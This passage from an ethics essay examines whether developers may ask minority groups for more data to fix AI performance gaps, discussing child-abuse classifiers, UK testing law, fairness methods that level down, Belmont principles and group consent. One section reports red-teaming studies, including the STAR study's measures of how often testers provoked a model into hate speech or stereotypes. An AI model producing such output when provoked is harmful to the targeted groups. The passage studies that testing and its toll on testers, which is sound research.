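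There is still a reasonable case for training a classifier on these images, because a better one could help police find children who are still in danger and stop new pictures of a known victim from spreading. If the police already hold the images for an investigation, training on their own secure computers adds fairly little to the exposure. Sending copies to technology companies would be much harder to defend. Some victims are now adults who could be asked for permission, but asking could be painful, and police don't know who many of the others are.

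### My Pictures Matter

An Australian project has tried to collect some of the training data with consent. In 2022 the AiLECS Lab, run by Monash University and the Australian Federal Police, asked adults to donate photographs of themselves as children. It wanted at least 100,000 pictures, according to The New Daily's *Childhood photos sought to help end abuse* (2022). Monash University's *Crowdsourcing to combat child abuse* explains that the photographs would teach a model to recognise children in safe situations, which would help it identify unsafe ones.

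The lab asked donors for pictures of themselves, not their children. A police official told the Port Stephens Examiner that the project also avoided pictures from the internet because the children in them had not consented. Donors can withdraw their photographs later. Monash holds the collection, and police researchers must follow the same rules as everyone else on the team, according to the Australian Federal Police's *AFP launches call to action to help combat child sexual abuse*. Rolan and Lewis, who work at the lab, argue that technology meant to prevent child exploitation should not depend on exploitative uses of data.

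Waiting until the children have grown up cleverly solves the problem of consent. These donors bear a burden that mostly benefits other people, but they do so voluntarily. But old family photographs may differ from the pictures children appear in today, and people with happy childhoods may be more willing to donate. More importantly, developers can't measure how often a classifier recognises abuse by testing it only on safe pictures. They could perhaps combine software that recognises children with software trained on adult pornography, but someone would still have to test the result on real abuse images.

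### The law on testing image generators

Developers of image generators have a related problem. They need to know whether their models can produce images of child abuse, but producing one is a crime even for a test. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledges that the law prevented companies from testing for this or exposed them to serious legal risk.

Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers write regulations that allow approved organisations to test whether a model can create illegal material. The UK government says these organisations could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. Ministers can attach conditions, suspend an approval, and make it a crime to break the conditions. The power does not extend to a general permission to collect victims' images and train classifiers on them.

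The Act also makes it an offence to make, possess or supply an image generator optimised for child sexual abuse material, with a maximum sentence of five years. The official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still marked this offence as "prospective" in August 2026. Victims have a direct interest in such a law because existing pictures of them have been used to abuse them again. The government's factsheet describes a web page linking to models that featured the likenesses of 128 named victims.

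### What red-teaming does to testers

Red-teamers can agree to the work and can quit, so recording what they do is seldom a problem. The harm comes from what they have to read and write. Some spend their days provoking a model into racist or sexually violent answers, and privacy techniques don't protect them from that.

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on the psychological effects of red-teaming. Most of the evidence comes from similar jobs. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024) notes that repeated exposure to harmful material has harmed content moderators and crowd workers, who are paid to do small online tasks. Red-teaming may add further strain because testers have to think up the abuse as well as look at it. Pendse (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argues that this adversarial role causes its own harms and suggests learning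 from how actors, therapists and conflict photographers protect their mental health.

Employers can warn testers about the content, encourage breaks, and let them refuse topics. These measures are cheap and sensible, but with so little research, it is hard to know how well they work. They also help less if a tester worries that refusing a topic will lose them future work.

### Matching testers to the group under attack

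A company that wants to know whether its model insults Black women, for example, might ask Black women to test it. They may notice insults that others miss, but they would also have to read a lot of abuse directed at people like themselves.

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) examined whether this matching helps. At Google DeepMind, 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a model, each trying to make it break a particular rule. For rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a group defined by race, gender or both. Half of the attacks on each group came from its own members and half from outsiders. Other participants then judged whether the model had broken the rule. The table shows how often they said it definitely or probably had.

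| Rule | Judges from outside the group | Judges from the group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 41% | 50% | Below 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 41% | 44% | 0.37 |

Members of the group flagged significantly more hate speech than outsiders, but the difference for stereotypes could easily be due to chance. The paper also combines the two rules, but gives the outsiders' rate as 30% in one place and 39% in another. Members were more likely to object to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, while outsiders were more likely to object when the model failed to challenge something offensive the user had written.

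A higher rate doesn't prove that the group's judges were right, because there is no independent answer to check them against. But Weidinger and colleagues make a good argument that the people a remark targets have more authority to say whether it is offensive.

Matching the attackers to the targeted group did not significantly change how often the attacks succeeded. If that holds for other models, a company can hire anyone to provoke the model and ask members of the group only to judge the results. Those members would still have to read abuse but not invent it. The participants earned at least a local living wage and could rest or opt out.

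Each member of a small group would still have to do more of the work. Weidinger and colleagues could not recruit as many nonbinary people, Asian men or Hispanic men as they wanted. A company that insisted on equal coverage would have to ask each of the few judges available from these groups to read more.

### Can artificial requests replace real ones?

A developer can also have a model write harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, then train a safety classifier on both. This doesn't require adding anyone's private conversations to the data or having testers spend hours inventing abuse. But like other simulated data, the examples can only reflect what the developer or the model already knows.

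Weidinger and colleagues' study suggests that invented conversations can differ greatly from real ones. The study compared three red-team collections with real conversations in which users had reported a bad answer. Requests for advice or recommendations made up about 30% of the real conversations but at most 1.3% of any red-team collection. The comparison is limited because people rather than a model wrote the red-team conversations, and the reported conversations did not necessarily involve misuse. But a model asked to imagine harmful requests could easily leave out similar kinds of requests.

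Even real conversations can mislead when they come from another service. The outside researchers who used Anthropic's tool first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative writing.

Artificial requests therefore seem better for correcting a known failure than for finding an unknown one. Few safety teams would have thought to test a classifier on Dungeons & Dragons. Once Clio had revealed the problem, Anthropic could have written thousands of imaginary battles to retrain its classifiers, without using more of the players' conversations. This could also work for security questions and CVs. The developer would still need some real conversations to check that false flags had become rarer, but it could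 ask security workers or job seekers to volunteer theirs.

People who misuse a model won't volunteer to be studied, so a developer still has to examine real traffic to measure how much misuse its classifier misses. Developers can't easily use artificial images of child abuse instead, because making them is illegal in Britain and they can depict real children.

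## When is it fair to ask more of a group?

Privacy techniques, synthetic data and consent reduce the burden of a correction, but developers still can't close some gaps unless more members of the group supply records. Whether a developer may ask for those records depends first on premise 1 of the dilemma, that the gap wrongs the group and developers should close it. A gap might be wrong in itself, or it might matter only because the model serves some people badly.

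### Is the gap itself the wrong?

Suppose a skin-cancer classifier detects 90% of cancers in light-skinned patients and 70% in dark-skinned patients. The table gives invented figures for three ways a developer could change the classifier.

| Change | Light-skinned patients | Dark-skinned patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Make it worse for light-skinned patients | 70% | 70% | None |
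| Make it better for dark-skinned patients | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Make it better for everyone, but unequally | 98% | 75% | 23 points |

Only the first change removes the gap, and it helps nobody. The last change widens the gap but finds more cancers in both groups.

In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the philosopher Derek Parfit separates two reasons for wanting equality. On the telic view, it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. On the deontic view, the objection is to the unjust way someone brought the inequality about, not to the inequality itself.

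The telic view faces what Parfit calls the Levelling Down Objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then removing it by any means is an improvement in at least one respect. It would be in one way better if everyone who can see went blind, even though no blind person would gain. Many people find this absurd. Egalitarians usually reply that they also value well-being, so they would judge the change much worse overall. Parfit (2012) rejects this reply because it still concedes that the mass blinding would be good in one way. Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection, and philosophers still disagree about it.

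A developer doesn't have to settle that dispute, because almost nobody thinks equality is the only thing that matters. On the deontic view, if a gap arose because a company trained on whatever photographs were cheapest, the company acted wrongly and should pay to repair it. The deontic view also implies that if nobody could have avoided the gap, there is no injustice to repair. There may still be a reason to help, because one can care especially about people who are badly off without caring how they compare with others. Parfit presents this as an alternative to valuing equality.

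### Levelling down in machine learning

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, show that popular methods for making models fair often level down. They imagine software that predicts who will get lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. A developer can relabel some Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk", starting with those the model is least sure about. This catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. If a gap remains when the false alarms become unacceptable, the developer can still close it by relabelling some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". This leaves more white patients undiagnosed without helping any Black patients.

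Developers seldom set out to make a model worse for one group. They typically ask for the most accurate model that treats the groups equally, and the way to get one with the least loss of accuracy is to change the least certain predictions in both groups. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran tutorial code from two widely used fairness toolkits, equality came partly from worse results for the better-served group. They also cite a study of computer vision in which most fairness methods lowered the average detection rate for every group. Developers often report only the size of the gap, which doesn't show whose results got worse.

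Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace the demand for equality with a minimum standard. If $r_g$ is the share of cancers the model detects in group $g$, the usual rule limits the gap between two groups, while theirs sets a floor $\tau$ for every group:

$$|r_a - r_b| \le \epsilon \qquad \text{or} \qquad r_g \ge \tau \ \text{ for every } g.$$

Making the model worse for someone can help satisfy a rule that requires equal performance across groups, but never one that sets a minimum for each group. Using a minimum to reach the same degree of equality usually reduces overall accuracy more. In cancer screening, that could mean more healthy people having biopsies. New records from the group may let a developer meet the minimum with fewer false alarms, which is a good reason to ask for them.

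A floor also gives the developer a reason to stop asking for more data. In the earlier example of a group with 1,000 training records, halving one part of its error took 3,000 new records, and halving it again took another 12,000. If the first 3,000 bring the group above a reasonable floor, the case for collecting the other 12,000 is much weaker, even if a gap remains. A company shouldn't set the floor alone, because a low floor would excuse bad service.

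### The Belmont rule

Medical researchers faced the question of whom to ask long before software developers did. In the 19th century, poor hospital patients bore most of the burden of research while private patients got most of the benefit. In the Tuskegee study, US researchers observed untreated syphilis in poor Black men and withheld effective treatment long after it became generally available.

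A US national commission wrote the Belmont Report in 1979, which the Department of Health and Human Services reproduces in *Read the Belmont Report*. The commission held that research should not unduly involve groups who are unlikely to benefit from it, and that researchers should not choose people because they are easy to reach or manipulate. When a study carries risks and offers no treatment, it held, researchers should turn first to people who are already less burdened, unless the study directly concerns a condition of the more burdened group.

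That exception matters here because light-skinned volunteers can't supply photographs of cancer on dark skin. A developer can therefore justify asking a burdened group first if the group needs the correction and nobody else can provide the data. Google's contractors allegedly sought out homeless people in Atlanta, in a way that would violate the rule against choosing people for convenience.

The trouble with the Belmont rule is that almost any company can promise that a group will benefit from a more accurate product, even though the people who supply the records may never be able to afford it. The commission also wrote the rule for biomedical and behavioural research, and explicitly declined to set policy for social experiments. A company that sells software may have no review committee to check its promises.

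### Fair selection of research subjects

MacKay and Saylor, in *Four Faces of Fair Subject Selection*, argue that choosing research subjects fairly involves four separate requirements:

- **Fair inclusion:** Studies should include enough kinds of people for the results to benefit society fairly.
- **Fair burden sharing:** Those best able to bear the burdens should bear them, and nobody should face excessive risks for other people's benefit.
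- **Fair opportunity:** People should have a fair chance to join a study that is likely to be good for them.
- **Fair distribution of third-party risks:** Researchers should consider who else might be harmed, and whether those people can bear it.

When police already watch a group closely, inclusion favours recording more of its members, while burden sharing favours recording fewer. MacKay and Saylor would accept some unfairness if it significantly advances the researchers' purpose, if no less unfair method would do so without unduly burdening them, and if the purpose outweighs both the wrong and whatever it prevents other people from doing. They favour inclusion in at least some conflicts with burden sharing, because they think knowledge that benefits everyone fairly is perhaps the most important goal of research.

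They also suggest that several studies can together satisfy fair inclusion, even if no single study includes everyone. For AI, this supports developers sharing one test collection instead of each recording the same small group.

The requirements are hard to apply without knowing which groups count. *Ethno-racial categorisations for biomedical studies* points out that many discussions of fair selection never explain how to define the groups. A developer could recruit many "Asian" volunteers and still have almost no dark-skinned South Asians. In *Context is needed when assessing fair subject selection*, Schaefer (2020) finds the four requirements helpful but thinks that applying them takes knowledge of the particular case.

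### Contextual integrity

A developer can choose people fairly and still misuse the information they provide. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that people should gather and share information in ways that fit the norms of the setting it comes from. She concludes that public surveillance violates a right to privacy and can amount to tyranny.

In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis explains how the theory works. One describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information, and the rules under which it moves. For a new technology, one compares the flow with the norms of a similar, established setting. A flow that breaks those norms may still be acceptable if it serves the purposes of the setting, or wider moral and political values, well enough.

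For example, a patient may let a dermatologist photograph a mole, expecting the picture to stay within medicine. Sending it to a hospital team that is improving cancer detection departs somewhat from that expectation but serves the purpose of medicine, while sending it to an insurer doesn't serve that purpose.

Diamantis objects that both steps leave a lot of room for argument, and that companies will usually win in court because they have more money and experience. A speech company might compare itself to a doctor when it asks for recordings and to a telephone company when it shares them. He also cites research concluding that the theory would further marginalise vulnerable people. The problem is serious for groups that the authorities have long watched, because the established norms may be part of the injustice. For example, it is normal for police to keep custody photographs, but that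 doesn't make it fair to use them for something else.

Raw data are also difficult for the theory of contextual integrity. Nissenbaum (2019) observes in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* that bare GPS coordinates can fall outside the theory's norms because they appear to have no meaning. The list of numbers that software computes from a face looks just as meaningless, but police can use it to find someone.

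### Group privacy and data justice

Defenders of group privacy hold that a group can have an interest in what outsiders learn about it, beyond each member's interest in their own record. MacKay and Saylor describe how researchers collected genetic material from members of the Havasupai Tribe in the United States, mainly to study diabetes, then used it to study schizophrenia, migration and inbreeding. Members of the tribe suffered psychological harm because they feared stigma, and such stigma can affect people who never gave a sample.

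This principle covers people whom individual consent leaves out. But unlike the Havasupai, a recognised tribe, many groups exist only in a company's software. *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination* (Naudts, 2024) notes that data analysis can sort people into new and sometimes "ethereal" categories. People whose voices suggest early Parkinson's disease may not know they belong to such a group, so they can hardly defend its privacy.

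Linnet Taylor's broader theory of data justice joins three concerns: people should be visible in data when they need to be, while keeping their privacy; they should share in the benefits of technology, while staying free to refuse it; and they should be able to challenge discrimination. It describes both sides of the dilemma well but gives no formula for ranking the concerns when they conflict, so it can't by itself settle whether a developer should record people or leave them alone.

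Asking for data can also be a way to postpone action. *Numbers will not save us* (2021) describes a young organiser in South Los Angeles who helped maintain a database of people killed by police. Outside groups, including university researchers, used the data without helping pay for its upkeep and often left out the victims' names. The article warns that such projects can make communities responsible for documenting harms the state already knows about. A developer who already has good evidence that a model fails a group should fix the model, or stop using it, before asking the group for further proof.

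### Three systems that need the same 3,000 records

Suppose three developers each want 3,000 new records from the same minority of 20,000 people. One is building a skin-cancer classifier, one a speech recogniser, and one a face-recognition system for the police. All three pay well and get informed consent.

| | Skin-cancer classifier | Speech recogniser | Police face recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
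| Who gains if errors fall | Patients in the group | Speakers who use the product | Police, crime victims, and people it would have misidentified |
| Can members avoid the finished system? | Usually | Sometimes | No |
| Main risk to members who gave no data | Small | Companies could infer illness or origin from their voices | Police can track them more reliably |
| Is it fair to ask? | Yes | Yes, with firm limits on other uses | Usually not, for training |

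The classifier meets most of the principles. The group needs it, nobody else can supply the pictures, and the data stay within medicine. Its makers should still keep the records secure and make sure patients in the group can get the test.

The speech recogniser is harder to judge because it has so many uses. It could help someone dictate a letter, or help an employer monitor a call centre. The Belmont rule supports asking for recordings much more strongly for the first use than for the second. Since the same model can do both, the developer would need licence terms that forbid the harmful uses, and someone willing to enforce them.

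Whether a group benefits from more accurate police face recognition depends on the alternative. The group would be better off than with today's software, because there would be fewer false matches and perhaps fewer wrongful arrests. But it may gain little compared with having no such software, and people who share Hassein's distrust of the police would expect it to lose. A developer who compares the new version only with today's software counts relief from the system's own mistakes as a benefit of the system.

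Mittelstadt and colleagues mention another example, a British plan to monitor foreign offenders with face-recognition smartwatches. If the software fails to recognise someone, the authorities may think that the person has broken the rules, and could deport them. The wearer has good reason to want better accuracy, but only because the state requires the watch.

The second comparison is also too one-sided to use alone, because many police forces already use the software and won't give it up soon. A Black Londoner could oppose the cameras and still want them to stop misidentifying people. But MacKay and Saylor's second condition depends on whether a less unfair method would work, and often one would. Police can set a stricter threshold, or refuse to arrest anyone on a match alone, without recording anybody new. Asking roughly 200 volunteers to help test the software is also easier to defend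 than asking 3,000 to help train it, because opponents of the software can use evidence of its errors too.

The systems involve the same number of records, the same pay and the same consent. The verdicts differ because the systems differ in whether greater accuracy serves the people recorded and whether the rest of the group can refuse the result.

### Withholding the system or using it only where it works

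A developer who decides not to ask for more records still has to decide what to do with a model that works badly for some people. Withholding it helps those people only if the alternative is better. Suppose again that the classifier detects 90% of cancers in light-skinned patients and 70% in dark-skinned patients, and that doctors without it detect 80% and 75%. Withholding it protects dark-skinned patients from a lower detection rate, but doctors then miss 10 more of every 100 cancers in light-skinned patients. If doctors detect only 65% of cancers in dark-skinned patients, withholding the classifier harms both groups.

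Temporarily withholding a benefit can still be useful as pressure. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare two American cases. Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than let Black and white residents share them. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry. Both took something away from everyone, but the county did so to help extend marriage to same-sex couples. A hospital that delays a classifier until it works for all its patients is closer to Benton County, as long as somebody is improving the classifier. The delay still harms patients whose cancers go undetected in the meantime. Insisting on representative data can also cause delays. *The next phase in Long COVID research* notes that enrolling severely disabled and housebound patients in clinical trials can delay the results.

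The hospital could instead use the classifier only for light-skinned patients. In the first example, light-skinned patients would get 90% detection and dark-skinned patients would keep the doctors' 75%, so nobody would be worse off than before. The levelling-down objection supports this choice. But the developer would have less reason to improve the model, staff would have to sort patients by skin colour, and dark-skinned patients might wait longer for an appointment. Some dark-skinned patients would also want the classifier, since someone who lives hours from a dermatologist may reasonably prefer a 70% chance of detection today to 75% in six months. The hospital could tell patients the error rates for people like them and let them choose.

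Keeping a human service works well when people can tell that the software has failed. A bank can let callers press a key to reach a person when its speech recogniser misunderstands them, without asking about anyone's accent or disability. Most of the burden falls on the bank, though callers from the group may spend longer on hold. This doesn't work for police cameras, because someone the software misidentifies may not find out until an officer stops them.

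### Making the majority or the developer pay

Recruiting from every group at the same rate would look fairer, but it could expose more people without sparing any member of the minority. If the minority makes up 10% of the population, a developer would have to recruit 30,000 people to get the 3,000 minority records it needs. If the other 27,000 records don't improve the model, collecting them is levelling down applied to privacy. It might still help the minority indirectly, because being in the dataset would no longer reveal that someone belongs to the minority, and a majority with its own data at stake might demand better security. Those benefits would have to be substantial to justify recording 27,000 more people.

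The majority can contribute in other ways, such as paying slightly more for the product or accepting a slightly less accurate one. Mittelstadt and colleagues would allow a loss of accuracy for one group only if it is necessary to improve results for another.

Making the developer pay is easier to justify, especially if its own choices caused the gap. Naudts draws on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who defined exploitation as a process in which people put in effort under others' control, for others' purposes and benefit. That definition is uncomfortably close to the European Disability Forum's complaint that companies would profit from disabled people's recordings. A company could answer the complaint by sharing its profits, giving the group the product for free, and accepting liability for leaks.

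A company facing high costs may, however, ignore a small group altogether. Klein and D'Ignazio (2024) argue in *Data Feminism for AI* that unregulated companies decide which people are worth collecting data about. The state could pay for records that no company finds profitable, provided it doesn't then use them for something else.

### Who can speak for the group?

A group veto would protect members who supply no data, which individual consent can't do. If 3,000 of the 20,000 members volunteer, the police developer has everything it needs, even if the other 17,000 object.

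But members of a group disagree, and a veto harms those who want the system. A man with Parkinson's disease who can no longer type may badly need a speech recogniser that other patients oppose because they fear insurers. A woman whose attacker is still free may want better police cameras in a neighbourhood where her brother has been wrongly stopped. Both siblings belong to the group, and both are right about how the system could affect them.

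A developer shouldn't choose the group's representatives, because it could pick people who are likely to agree with it. Community leaders may also overlook poorer members, women or smaller minorities within the group. Naudts explains Young's ideal of self-determination as the view that each person should be able to take part in the decisions that govern their life. That ideal supports having representatives whom members can replace, open meetings, and a published record of objections.

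A developer should need more agreement from a group when its members can't easily avoid the finished system. People can decline a skin test, so asking each volunteer is enough. A group veto would mostly stop willing patients from helping themselves. With the speech recogniser, objectors have more reason to restrict how insurers and employers use it than to stop other people from contributing their voices.

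Nobody can opt out of a police camera on a public street, so a volunteer's consent shouldn't settle the matter for everyone else. An elected council has more authority to decide, but a group that makes up 10% of the voters can easily lose the vote. The council could therefore require approval from a body that members of the group elect, and make that approval expire after a few years. If no such body exists, waiting is usually safer, because the council can approve cameras later but can't recall every copy of 3,000 face images. Waiting would also harm the woman whose attacker is still free, and the council should have to explain its decision to her as well.
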